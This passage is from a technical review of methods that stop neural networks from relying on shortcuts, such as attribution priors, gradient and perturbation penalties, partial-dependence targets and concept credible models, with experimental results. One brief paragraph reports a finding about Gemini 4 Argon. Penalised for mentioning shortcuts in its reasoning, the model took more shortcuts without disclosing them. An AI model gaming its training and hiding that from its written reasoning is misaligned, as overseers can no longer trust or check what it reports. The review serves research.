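The expectation E is over training examples x′ and values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. During training, one random draw per example at each step is enough, since the errors average out over thousands of steps. Erion and colleagues found that this approach converged in less than a sixth of the time integrated gradients needed in a synthetic test of removing a model's dependence on one of two correlated features.

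For a linear model, the expected gradient is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. A patient of average age therefore has an attribution of zero for age, even if the model relies heavily on age. Erion and colleagues measure the overall importance of feature i by averaging its absolute attributions over all examples, which gives a single value φ̄ᵢ.

The first prior is that adjacent pixels should have similar effects on an image's classification. The penalty is the sum, over all images, of the absolute differences between the attributions of horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels. The researchers first divide each image's attributions by their standard deviation, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making all the attributions smaller.

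They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. With heavy random noise added to the test images, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one, but on clean images its accuracy was 85%, compared with 93% for the ordinary network. A weaker penalty kept clean accuracy at 92.5% but gave only a modest gain under noise. These results are evidence about robustness to noise more than about shortcuts, because the test didn't break a link between a misleading feature and the label.

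**Related genes.** The second prior uses a network of known interactions between genes. If Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j, the penalty is

Σ Wᵢⱼ(φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)²

so genes that work together should matter to a similar degree. The task was to predict how strongly a drug acts on the tumour cells of patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, from the activity of their genes. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Over ten retrainings, the prior raised the share of variance that the model explained (p = 0.002).

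Several controls suggest that the improvement came from the biological information in the prior. A gene network with the same number of links placed at random did no better than no prior (p = 0.23), and five extra rounds of training without the penalty did no better either. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients did not help significantly. Erion and colleagues also found 155 biological pathways among the most important genes with the prior and 2 without it. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the penalty spreads importance across related genes by design, while a model trained without it may pick a single gene from each correlated group.

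The third prior encodes the belief that a few features should have most of the importance. It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when every feature has the same φ̄ᵢ and approaches 1 when one feature has all the importance, so the penalty is its negative. An L1 penalty is a less direct way to get a sparse model because it depends on the total size of the weights. It is 1 for a single feature with a weight of 1, but only 0.5 for 50 features with weights of 0.01 each.

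The researchers trained models on samples of only 100 people to predict ten-year survival, using 118 features from a US health survey of 13,000 people. Over 200 such samples, the sparsity prior gave a higher average AUC and a sparser model than L1 penalties on the weights or on the gradients (p < 0.0001 for each comparison).

These priors differ in how much they can correct a shortcut. In the three-feature example, the correct model uses C and U equally and the worst one uses S and U equally. Both are equally sparse, so the sparsity prior penalises them equally. A gene-style link between C and U can distinguish them, and the expert only has to know that C and U belong together to specify it. If the features are on the same scale, the link's penalty is proportional to t² for t between 0 and 1, so it is smallest for the correct model.

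### Targets that the model learns

Sometimes an expert knows which properties make a feature likely to matter but not how those properties translate into importance. A geneticist may suspect that frequently mutated genes affect the response to a drug without being able to say by how much. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, leave that translation to a second network. The main network f predicts the outcome from the features. The second network g takes a description of one feature, such as a gene's mutation frequency and whether it regulates other genes, and returns a predicted importance. The loss is

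average prediction loss of f + λ Σ ‖attributions of f − importances predicted by g‖₁

where the sum runs over the training examples and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. f makes its predictions, and the computer calculates their expected gradients.
2. g computes an importance for every gene from its description.
3. With g held fixed, f takes one small step that lowers its prediction error and moves its attributions towards g's importances.
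4. With f held fixed, g takes one small step that moves its importances towards f's attributions.
5. The cycle repeats with the updated networks.

This is less circular than it may look because g has only a few units and no access to the patients' data. It always gives genes with the same description the same importance. If f uses several highly connected genes to predict the response, g also raises the target for other highly connected genes, including those whose data are too noisy to show a link with the response.

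Weinberger and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with thousands of genes and few patients. The first was to predict the level of amyloid-β, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, from 1,742 samples. The second was to predict the response to one leukaemia drug in 217 patients. The table gives the mean squared error over five splits of the data, with standard errors.

| Model | Alzheimer's marker | Leukaemia drug |
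|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.938 ± 0.106 |
| Network with L1 penalty on weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.838 ± 0.070 |
| Gene descriptions as extra inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.158 ± 0.117 |
| Learned targets from random noise | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.915 ± 0.079 |
| Learned targets from gene descriptions | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.786 ± 0.065 |

The learned targets performed best on both tasks, and replacing the descriptions with noise removed most or all of the gain. But the standard errors are large compared with the improvement over a plain L1 penalty, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. On the leukaemia task, g assigned the highest importance mainly to genes whose activity is linked to that of many other genes. Biologists already suspected these genes of driving cancer.

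The method is weak against shortcuts because the network g learns from f's attributions, which come from the source population. If the features that record a hospital's routine all have similar descriptions, g could learn that such features are important and strengthen f's dependence on them.

### Word importances from a larger model

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, to sort short requests by what the user wants, and takes its attribution targets from a larger language model. LIME, a common method for measuring word importance, hides random words, records how a model's output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. The paper shows that LIME tends to highlight words that similar categories share. For example, "alarm" suggests that a request concerns alarms, but it doesn't distinguish setting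 an alarm from asking about one, while "check" does. A penalty based on LIME's word importances can therefore reinforce a model's confusion between similar categories.

The proposed remedy gives the larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full list of categories along with the request. It then hides random sets of words and records a score zᵢ that rises with the probability of the correct category. If mᵢ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words remain, the word importances α minimise

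Σ(zᵢ − αᵀmᵢ)² + λ‖α‖²

This is ridge regression with words in place of features. The method combines the result with importances from LIME and integrated gradients, and penalises the squared distance between this combined target and the small model's attributions.

On Banking77, a set of about 13,000 customer questions in 77 categories, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.5%. On questions altered by adding or swapping in keywords from a different category, it rose from 70.3% to 85.0%. The researchers chose these keywords using their own word importances, which may favour their method. With only five training examples per category, the combined target reached 78.6% on the ordinary test. Integrated gradients alone reached 79.1%, so the extra sources did not always help.

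### The shape of an effect

Experts in engineering and the natural sciences often know the shape of a relation. Concrete gains strength quickly in its first days and then more and more slowly, roughly in line with the logarithm of its age. Partial dependence turns such knowledge into a target. The *partial dependence* of a model on a feature is its average prediction when that feature has a given value and the other features vary as they do in the data:

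PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, other features of example i)

The value at seven days is the average of the N predictions when every sample's age is set to seven days and its ingredients are left unchanged. Repeating this for other ages gives a curve. *Sensitivity Direction Learning with Neural Networks* notes that analysts already compare such curves with domain knowledge, but that this only helps them judge a model, not correct it.

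Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, put the comparison into the loss:

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × average of (PD(v) − h(v))²

The expert supplies only the form of the target curve h, such as a × ln(age) + b, and training estimates a and b. The procedure first fits h to the outcomes. It then trains the network for 50 passes through the data with h fixed, updates a and b to match the network's current curve, and repeats these two steps.

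The results depended heavily on the values v at which the curves were compared. These can be the values in the training data or evenly spaced values over a wider range. Claes and colleagues trained networks on concrete samples no more than 15 days old and tested them on older ones. When they compared the curves at evenly spaced ages, the errors were close to those of networks trained on all ages. Comparing the curves only at the ages in the training data gave little or no improvement over ordinary training, because the penalty then had no effect on the network's behaviour beyond 15 days. They found the same pattern when predicting the acidity of lakes and rivers from alkalinity, training on low values and testing on high ones.

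The form of the curve doesn't have to be exactly right. When Claes and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a square root, the penalty no longer helped within the range of the training data, but it helped almost as much as before on older concrete. Both curves rise and flatten, which was apparently enough to stop the predictions from drifting. When the true effect was a straight line, the penalty made almost no difference, because an ordinary network could learn the line from 50 examples.

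Correlated features make partial dependence hard to interpret, because the calculation combines values that rarely or never occur together. This can help when correcting shortcuts. In the three-feature example, S always equals C in the data, but the calculation changes S while holding C fixed. The curve for S then has slope t, and a flat target for it selects t = 0. Claes and colleagues suggest that evenly spaced comparisons can likewise make a model use the intended feature instead of its correlates, though they did not test this separately.

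### A worked example with two correlated inputs

The three-feature example is a special case because all its models fit the training data perfectly. Suppose instead that, at the source hospital, the shortcut S predicts the outcome slightly better than C, perhaps because C is hard to measure. The correlation with the outcome is 0.8 for S and 0.7 for C, and the correlation between C and S is 0.8. All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1.

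An expert says that S should contribute nothing, so its attribution target is 0. If a linear model has weight b on S, its expected gradient for S is b × S, which has an average square of b². The loss is therefore the mean squared error plus λb². The last column of the table gives the error at a second hospital, where C is as informative as before but S is unrelated to both C and the outcome. Always guessing the average outcome would give an error of 1 at either hospital.

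| Penalty | Weight on C | Weight on S | Error at source | Error at second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 1.24 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Target of 0 for S, λ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Target of 0 for S, λ = 10 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Without a penalty, the model relies mostly on S and does worse than guessing at the second hospital. The attribution target moves most of the weight to C. At λ = 1, it reduces accuracy at the source about as much as ridge regression does, but the error at the second hospital is a third lower. Cross-validation at the source would choose no penalty, since every row below the first has a higher source error.

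The opposite advice would also look better on the source data. If the expert wrongly set the target for C to 0, a very strong penalty would leave a model that uses only S, with an error of 0.36 at the source and 1.64 at the second hospital. The correct advice, enforced as strictly, gives an error of 0.51 at both. A strong sparsity prior would also leave only S, because it favours using one input, no matter which, and S fits the source data better.

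## How does this differ from training on explanations of single examples?

In the example with two correlated inputs, the expert's single instruction, that S should contribute nothing, applied to every patient. Explanation-based training collects such knowledge one example at a time. An annotator marks the hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray as irrelevant, then does the same for the next image, where the tag may be somewhere else. The loss then penalises attributions to the marked areas.

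The distinction hardly matters for a linear model because its input gradients are the same for every patient. In the three-feature example, marking S as irrelevant for a single patient would be enough to select t = 0. A deep network's gradients vary between inputs, so a correction for one image may have little effect on others.

### Marking what is irrelevant

Zaidan and colleagues had already used passages highlighted by annotators to train text classifiers in 2007. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the idea into a penalty that works for any model with input gradients. The annotators supply a mask A, a table of ones and zeros in which Aₙd = 1 means that feature d should be irrelevant to the prediction for example n. The loss is

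cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂‖θ‖²

Cross-entropy is the standard prediction loss for classifiers, and pₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to class k for example n. The middle term sums the squared input gradients at the marked places, which amounts to an attribution target of zero there. Examples without marks add nothing to it. The last term is a ridge penalty on the network's weights.

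The penalty makes gradients small on irrelevant features but does not reward large ones on relevant features. Ross and colleagues point out that a relevant feature's gradient can rightly be close to zero when the model is far from changing its decision, and that nobody knows in advance how large it should be. They prefer a separate mask for each example because many features matter only in some contexts. They also prefer penalising the features marked as irrelevant to deleting them, because annotators make mistakes.

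Their best-known test uses images of handwritten digits, each with a small grey square in a random corner as a decoy. The shade of the square depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, although the same network reaches 96% on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients on the squares raised test accuracy to 96%. Because the researchers had placed the squares themselves, their masks were complete and exact, which is rare for real annotations.

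Choosing λ₁ by cross-validation would again favour the shortcut, so Ross and colleagues instead raise it until the prediction loss and the gradient penalty are about the same size. Missing this value by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ made the network's predictions no better than random.

On small colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, the method needed masks for about 1,000 examples, 5% of the training set, to make the network switch rules. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some examples with masks.

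One variant needs no masks. It trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients, trains another network with those features penalised, and repeats. An expert can then choose among models that rely on different evidence. On the decoy digits, one repetition recovered normal accuracy, though some later networks went back to using the squares.

### Skin patches, plant leaves and a radiologist's gaze

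The decoy squares have a natural counterpart in a public collection of skin photographs, ISIC. About half of the photographs of benign lesions show a coloured patch, such as a plaster, and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried to stop a network from using the patch with a method they call contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). Contextual decomposition follows a chosen group of pixels through the network, layer by layer, and splits the output into β, the group's contribution, and γ, everything else. The penalty is

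λ Σ |β − target|

with a target of zero for each patch. Because β comes out of the same forward pass as the prediction, training does not have to differentiate gradients, and it needs much less memory.

A program made the masks by dividing each photograph into segments and marking those whose colour differed strongly from typical Caucasian skin. This annotation takes almost no manual work, although the rule would probably need changing for darker skin. The table shows the resulting AUCs, averaged over three runs.

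| Training | Photographs without patches | All photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, with patched photographs left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

CDEP gave a small improvement, and leaving out the patched photographs achieved half of it on the harder test. The gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it with small batches and kept them from searching widely for good settings.

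Scientists can also correct a model while it trains. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues did this with plant scientists in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations* (2020). According to Heo, Piratla and colleagues in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, the task was to tell healthy leaves from leaves with a fungal disease, and standard networks used traces of the nutrient solution behind the leaf. In the interactive version, the scientist sees a prediction with its explanation and corrects the explanation if it highlights the background. Training then continues with the correction, so the scientist works only on mistakes the model has made.

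For radiologists, an eye tracker could replace drawing masks. It records where they look as they read an image, and the regions they ignore become the mask. This takes them almost no extra time, but gaze is a noisy record of relevance because radiologists also look at things to rule them out, and they may take in an important area at a glance. A mask with values between 0 and 1 therefore suits gaze data better than a strict division into relevant and irrelevant.

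### Comparing the two kinds of knowledge

| | Priors and targets from a field's knowledge | Explanation-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the knowledge | The literature or a few specialists | People who look at individual examples, or a program that finds a known artefact |
| Scope | One statement for every example | One example at a time |
| Cost | The same for a hundred examples or a million | Grows with the number of examples marked by hand |
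| Does anyone have to notice the shortcut first? | Not with a list of relevant features, but yes with a zero target for a named shortcut | Usually, because most methods use marks of what is irrelevant |
| What it can express | The direction, size or shape of an effect, and relations between features | Where the evidence is in a particular image or text |

Explanations of single examples work better for photographs, because a pixel that belongs to a patch in one picture can show skin in the next, and no fixed target for that pixel would be right for both. Fixed targets work better for tabular data. A mask can train a model to ignore a patient's asthma, but it cannot specify that asthma should raise the predicted risk, so it is of little use when the model has failed to learn a dependence.

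Training on explanations of single examples requires someone to notice the shortcut first. This is a serious limitation, since an annotator who has never thought about scanners will not mark their traces. The EYE penalty acts on every unlisted feature, so nobody has to notice the shortcut.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Liu and Avci's zero target for identity words is a single rule that a program applies to each comment, and the colour rule for skin patches works the same way. People can also mark many images at once by judging a network's internal features. Heo and colleagues cite Salient ImageNet, a collection with masks for 52,521 images in 232 categories obtained this way.

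### Flat at the examples, steep between them

A penalty on gradients at the training examples does not control the model's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a scanner feature S is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and a network's output includes the term 3S² − 2S³. The slope of this term is 6S − 6S², which is 0 at both values, so the gradient penalty is also 0. The penalty therefore does not reduce the network's dependence on the scanner, even though the output rises by 1 when S goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would detect the dependence in this case.

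Heo and colleagues found the same behaviour in a trained network. They used points with two coordinates, an informative horizontal one and a vertical one that was a shortcut. A network that ignored the shortcut would separate the classes with vertical lines. With the gradient penalty, the boundary was close to vertical at every training point but curved elsewhere. Only a strong additional penalty on the weights straightened it.

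They also prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Suppose we know that a function has zero slope along the shortcut at every training example. Heo and colleagues show that changing the shortcut by δ can still change the prediction, by an amount with a lower bound proportional to

δ × E[1/ℓ²]

where ℓ is the length scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change noticeably. The bound becomes small only if ℓ is very large, which means that the function is very smooth. In a deep network, the usual way to get smoothness is a penalty on all the weights, and that also weakens the response to real features. The theorem is about Gaussian processes, so for deep networks it is an analogy that the experiment supports.

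Their alternative is to change the marked features during training and require the right answer anyway:

loss(f(x), y) + λ × max loss(f(x + m × ε), y)

The mask m confines the change ε to the marked features, and the maximum is over all changes up to a chosen size κ. This maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so one can instead average over random changes, search for a bad one by following the gradient, or calculate bounds guaranteed to contain every possible output. A second theorem limits how far the prediction can move after such training, in proportion to the largest distance, along the shortcut, between any possible input and the nearest one on which the model has a low loss. If training covers the shortcut's whole range, the limit is close to zero without the need for extra smoothness.

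Perturbation has its own weakness when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose there are D shortcuts that each equal the label exactly, and one real feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random changes in the shortcuts gives the real feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one shortcut but 0.10 for 90. D can be much larger in photographs, where a patch can cover thousands of pixels.

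The table gives some of Heo and colleagues' results as worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group of examples where it is least accurate, such as benign lesions without a patch. Their version of the decoy is harder than the original because it fills half the image.

| Training | Digits with a decoy | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
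| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Searched perturbations | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Searched perturbations and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The jump on the digits comes from combining methods with opposite faults, as gradients measured on a related combination suggest. The gradient penalty almost removed the response to the decoy but also weakened the response to the digit. Training with perturbations kept a strong response to the digit but left some of the decoy's influence.

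CDEP did no better than ordinary training on two of the three tasks. Heo and colleagues used a different network and decoy from Rieger and colleagues, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that the method is sensitive to the set-up. There were no leaf photographs from outside the laboratory, so the test replaced the background with a uniform colour. The leaf figures therefore measure how well the model ignores the background, and are weaker evidence of how it would do in a field.

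### Controlling the steepest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, answer the local weakness by keeping the gradient penalty and extending it to the surroundings of each example. Their method is called robustly right for the right reasons, and its loss is

prediction loss + λ × max ‖m × ∇f(x + m × ξ)‖

where the maximum is over changes ξ smaller than ε. Training is then a min-max problem. The inner step looks for the place near the example where the model responds most strongly to the marked features, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to weaken that response.

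In the scanner example, the slope of 3S² − 2S³ is 0 at S = 0 but 0.54 at S = 0.1, so the new penalty is no longer zero. If the slope stays below δ throughout the range, changing S by ε can change the output by at most δ × ε. This bound holds only for changes in S of up to ε, so ε should be large enough to cover the values that the shortcut might take in the target population.

The inner maximum again has to be approximated, by random sampling, gradient search or guaranteed bounds. Ghitu and colleagues report about 20% fewer test errors across their experiments than with the best earlier methods. On the plant leaves, guaranteed bounds raised worst-group accuracy to 82.3%, compared with 76.0% for a combination of perturbations and the gradient penalty. On the skin lesions, random sampling was best, at 78.2% compared with 70.9%. But random sampling reached only 66.5% on the leaves and varied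 greatly between runs, so the gain depends on choosing a suitable approximation. Ghitu and colleagues give no results with guaranteed bounds for their largest networks.

Ghitu and colleagues then tested the methods with scarce or poor annotations. As the number of masks fell, worst-group accuracy dropped quickly for the older methods but barely changed for the version with guaranteed bounds until no masks were left. They conclude that annotating 20% of the examples can be enough.

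Errors in the masks mattered more, and their effect depended on the kind of error. Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they suppressed real evidence along with the shortcut. Shifting or misplacing masks also hurt, especially when the masks were large. Shrinking them had little effect, so it seems safer for an annotator who is unsure where a patch ends to mark too little than too much. Ghitu and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritise the quality of masks over their number.

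In a first version of the experiment, Ghitu and colleagues removed masks but left the ordinary weight penalty unchanged. For every method that used a weight penalty, accuracy barely changed, however many masks they removed. They suspect that in many earlier studies the weight penalty produced much of the improvement credited to the explanations, or was at least necessary for it. This agrees with Heo and colleagues' finding that the gradient penalty needs strong smoothing. Comparing with an unpenalised model is therefore not enough to show that annotations helped, and the control should have the same weight penalty and no masks.

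### Do guided models use the marked words?

In text classification, people mark the words that justify a label (the rationale), and the loss rewards attributions that match them. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) asked in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* whether such training makes a model rely on those words. They trained a language model to classify short film reviews as positive or negative and measured its attributions with several methods, including some not used in training.

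Some models were guided through the attention weights of the network's top layer, a common choice that takes little compute. Others were guided through attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, with a strict limit on how far the attributions could depart from the rationales. DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network, was used only as a check. Agreement in the table is the AUC for separating marked from unmarked words in short reviews like those used in training. The last two rows give F1 scores out of 100 on reviews from other sources. F1 balances false alarms against missed cases.

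| | No guidance | Top-layer attention | Strict guidance through rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, top-layer attention | 0.356 | 0.786 | 0.632 |
| Agreement, attention rollout | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.891 |
| Agreement, DecompX | 0.575 | 0.578 | 0.813 |
| Longer film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 94.4 | 95.1 | 92.4 |

With guidance through the top layer, the attributions that the loss measured came to resemble the rationales, but most other attributions hardly changed. The network satisfied the penalty by changing its last layer, while the lower layers kept using the same words as before. It still did slightly better on reviews from other sources, mainly because fewer of the 15 training runs turned out badly. Greater reliance on the marked words can't explain this gain, because the network hardly relied on them more than before.

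Strict guidance through rollout changed what the network used, according to every attribution method, but it made the classifier worse. One plausible reason is that people mark enough words to justify a label, not every word that carries information about it. Ferreira and colleagues tested one task and one pre-trained model, using data with no planted shortcut, so their result leaves open whether masks work against a known artefact. It does show that one cannot verify a correction with the attribution method used in the loss.

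*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a parallel in language models. When a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts less often, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Another objection, from Tao and Shokri's *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), is that penalising wrong reasons need not lead a model to the right one, since it can move on to another wrong reason. They also argue that the gradients of the two losses may conflict, so that training stalls. In their experiments, the gradient penalty rarely beat ordinary training. For one task, they trained networks on 50 images to tell whether a triangle points upwards, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles, to which the same rule applies. Ordinary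 networks scored 71.3%, and those trained with the gradient penalty scored 59.6%.

Their own method asks annotators to mark the relevant part of each image and alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training on the labels. The second blanks out everything except the marked part and adjusts a layer inside the network so that the full image produces features like those of the blanked one. This scored 83.3% on the pentagons. When only five of the 50 training triangles pointed upwards, marking those five raised the score from 57.3% to 61.8%. The triangles had no planted shortcut, so this tests whether marking helps a network learn a rule from little data. If the shortcut is already known, Tao and Shokri think it simpler to remove it from the data, and the small gap between the results of CDEP and of leaving out the patched photographs supports this view.

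### Explanations against group labels

Some corrections use group labels instead of explanations. A group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as benign lesions with a patch. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a network, on equal numbers of examples from each group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives groups with high losses more weight during training. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared both methods with corrections based on explanations. They deliberately made data scarce, and most tasks had 800 training images, only eight of them in the smallest group, and two images from that group for choosing the settings.

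They did not test the original gradient penalty. The nearest relative in their comparison, RR-ClArC, first finds a direction v in the network's internal representation a that separates images with the shortcut from images without it. It then penalises the output's sensitivity to movement in that direction:

(∇ₐf · v)²

RR-ClArC can deal with a colour cast that affects a whole image, which no mask could separate from the evidence. But someone has to identify which images contain the shortcut in order to find v, so the method uses much the same information as the group-based methods.

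Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) is more like a conversation with an expert. A generative model alters each image until the classifier changes its answer, and a judge decides whether the image has actually changed class. If only the shortcut has changed, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups. In the first tumour task, the hospital's colour cast appeared with both labels, and in the second with only one. The follicle task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, where size is a naturally occurring shortcut.

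| Correction | Tumour slides, first task | Tumour slides, second task | Follicles | Mean of all nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 63.2% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 72.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 75.4% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

The explanation-based corrections did better on average, but neither of the two in the table helped on the second tumour task, while both group-based methods helped. The group-based methods were also at a disadvantage because data was scarce. Deep feature reweighting normally retrains on images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images, most of which the network already classified correctly. The ranking might be different if the smallest group had hundreds of images.

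Results for RR-ClArC also depended on the source of the group labels. When Delzer and Bender replaced the true labels with ones from clustering the network's attributions, the corrected network's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. CFKD doesn't need group labels, but its judge in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, which would not exist in practice. A human expert acting as the judge would have to assess four altered versions of each training and validation image, or about 4,000 images for a typical task in the study.

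## When does a knowledge-based penalty remove a spurious dependence?

Most of the corrections in that comparison need someone who can recognise the shortcut, either to label groups or to judge altered images. Wang and colleagues, whose paper also supplied the three-feature example, however, designed *concept credible models* for cases where experts can name relevant features but nobody knows the shortcut.

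Concept credible models build on the *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts concepts that people can name, such as bone spurs, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. If the concepts contain no information about the scanner, the prediction cannot depend on it. But the model also cannot use any relevant feature that nobody listed. Most clinicians asked how to recognise chronic obstructive lung disease on an X-ray would mention over-inflated lungs but not a narrowed windpipe, which an earlier network had learned to use. A concept credible model therefore adds a second channel that learns from the whole image, and restricts this channel to keep the shortcut out.

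### Two assumptions

C again stands for the known concepts, U for the unknown ones and S for the shortcut. The first assumption is that changing the shortcut does not change the known concepts. If X(s) is the image as it would have looked with the shortcut set to s, then

C(X(s)) = C(X(s′)) for all s and s′

Bone spurs satisfy the assumption because using another scanner does not give a patient bone spurs. They can still be more common among patients X-rayed on one scanner, because the assumption rules out an effect of the scanner on the concept, not a correlation between them.

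The second assumption is that the shortcut adds nothing about the label once the known concepts are given:

P(Y | C, S) = P(Y | C)

If the scanner predicts arthritis only because patients with bone spurs tend to be scanned on it, someone who already knows whether a patient has bone spurs learns nothing more about arthritis from knowing which scanner was used. Neither assumption can be tested without knowing S, so in practice both depend on the experts' judgement.

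### The residual method and the EYE method

The residual method trains a concept bottleneck model, freezes it, and trains a second model on the whole image to predict the first model's error. The final prediction is the sum of the two models' outputs. In the three-feature example, where Y = C + U and S = C in training, if C and U are uncorrelated, the first model predicts C. The remainder is U, which S does not help predict. Wang and colleagues prove that the linear version recovers the true coefficients in this case.

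The method can fail if U is correlated with S. With a correlation of 0.5, the first model gives C a weight of 1.5, because C also predicts part of U. The remainder is U − 0.5C, which equals U − 0.5S in training. If the second model uses S for the correction, the shortcut returns with a weight of −0.5.

The EYE method trains both channels together. It combines the known concepts with the features in the last layer of a standard network and applies the EYE penalty to the weights, treating the known concepts as the listed features. The correct weights (1 for C, 1 for U and 0 for S) have the lowest penalty of all the perfect fits, so the method finds them even when U is correlated with S.

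Wang and colleagues choose the largest λ at which accuracy on validation data is not significantly worse than that of a standard model, rather than the λ with the best validation performance, as in ordinary cross-validation. This rule needs no data from the target population, and it works well when the shortcut is redundant, as the second assumption requires. When the shortcut does add information, removing it lowers accuracy on the source data, so the rule selects a λ too small to eliminate the dependence.

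### Birds and chest X-rays

Wang and colleagues first tested both methods on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The known concepts were attributes such as beak colour, which a separate network predicted from the photographs. The shortcut was the amount of random noise added to each image, as if some species were harder to photograph. The researchers tied the noise to the species only through the known concepts, so both assumptions held. The table shows accuracy on test photographs with the same link between noise and species, and on photographs without added noise.

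| Model | Noise linked to species | No added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Known concepts alone | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Known concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Residual method | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| EYE method | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The standard network lost 20 points when the noise disappeared, while the two new methods lost almost nothing and beat the known concepts alone. The third row separates the effect of the penalty from that of the concepts. Giving the network the concepts as extra inputs recovered about 14 points, and the EYE penalty added 5.5 more. As with a colour cast, no mask could isolate this shortcut. Attribution maps did not reveal it, because they highlighted the bird for every model, including the one that relied on the noise.

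The researchers broke the first assumption by training the concept predictor on photographs whose noise was linked to the species. Both methods outperformed the alternatives until this link reached its maximum. The researchers broke the second assumption by replacing more and more of the concepts with random numbers, so that the noise level carried information the remaining concepts lacked. Both methods again outperformed the alternatives, which suggests that a concept list with many useless entries can still help. They performed like the standard network only when no real concepts were left.

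In the harder chest X-ray test, the task was to detect fluid in the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers discarded some of the training images so that sex had a correlation of 0.65 with the diagnosis. The known concepts were the 2,048 numbers in the last layer of a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, rather than a list written by an expert. An enlarged heart is a related condition that had almost no correlation with sex in these data, but some of the 2,048 numbers could still reflect the patient's sex, so the first assumption is uncertain. The second assumption is false because sex helps to predict the diagnosis in the resampled data.

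In this experiment, the penalty reduced the dependence on sex but did not remove it. All the models did worse as the correlation between sex and diagnosis in the test data moved away from its training value and then reversed. The EYE method did best overall. It outperformed the model using only the known concepts most clearly when the test data resembled the training data, and the other models most clearly when the correlation was reversed. When the training correlation was stronger, the model using only the known concepts did better than the EYE method on test data that differed greatly from the training data.

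### When the shortcut overlaps with unknown features

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion. It compares L1, L2 and EYE penalties with two causal penalties, both L2 penalties with a separate weight for each feature. Causal regularisation sets the weight to 1 divided by the probability that the feature causes the label. Causal effect regularisation sets it to 1 divided by the feature's estimated effect on the label. Hong and colleagues treat these two as equivalent and test only the second. Their L1 and L2 penalties leave the known concepts unpenalised and apply only to U and S, which the model receives mixed together.

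Their synthetic label is

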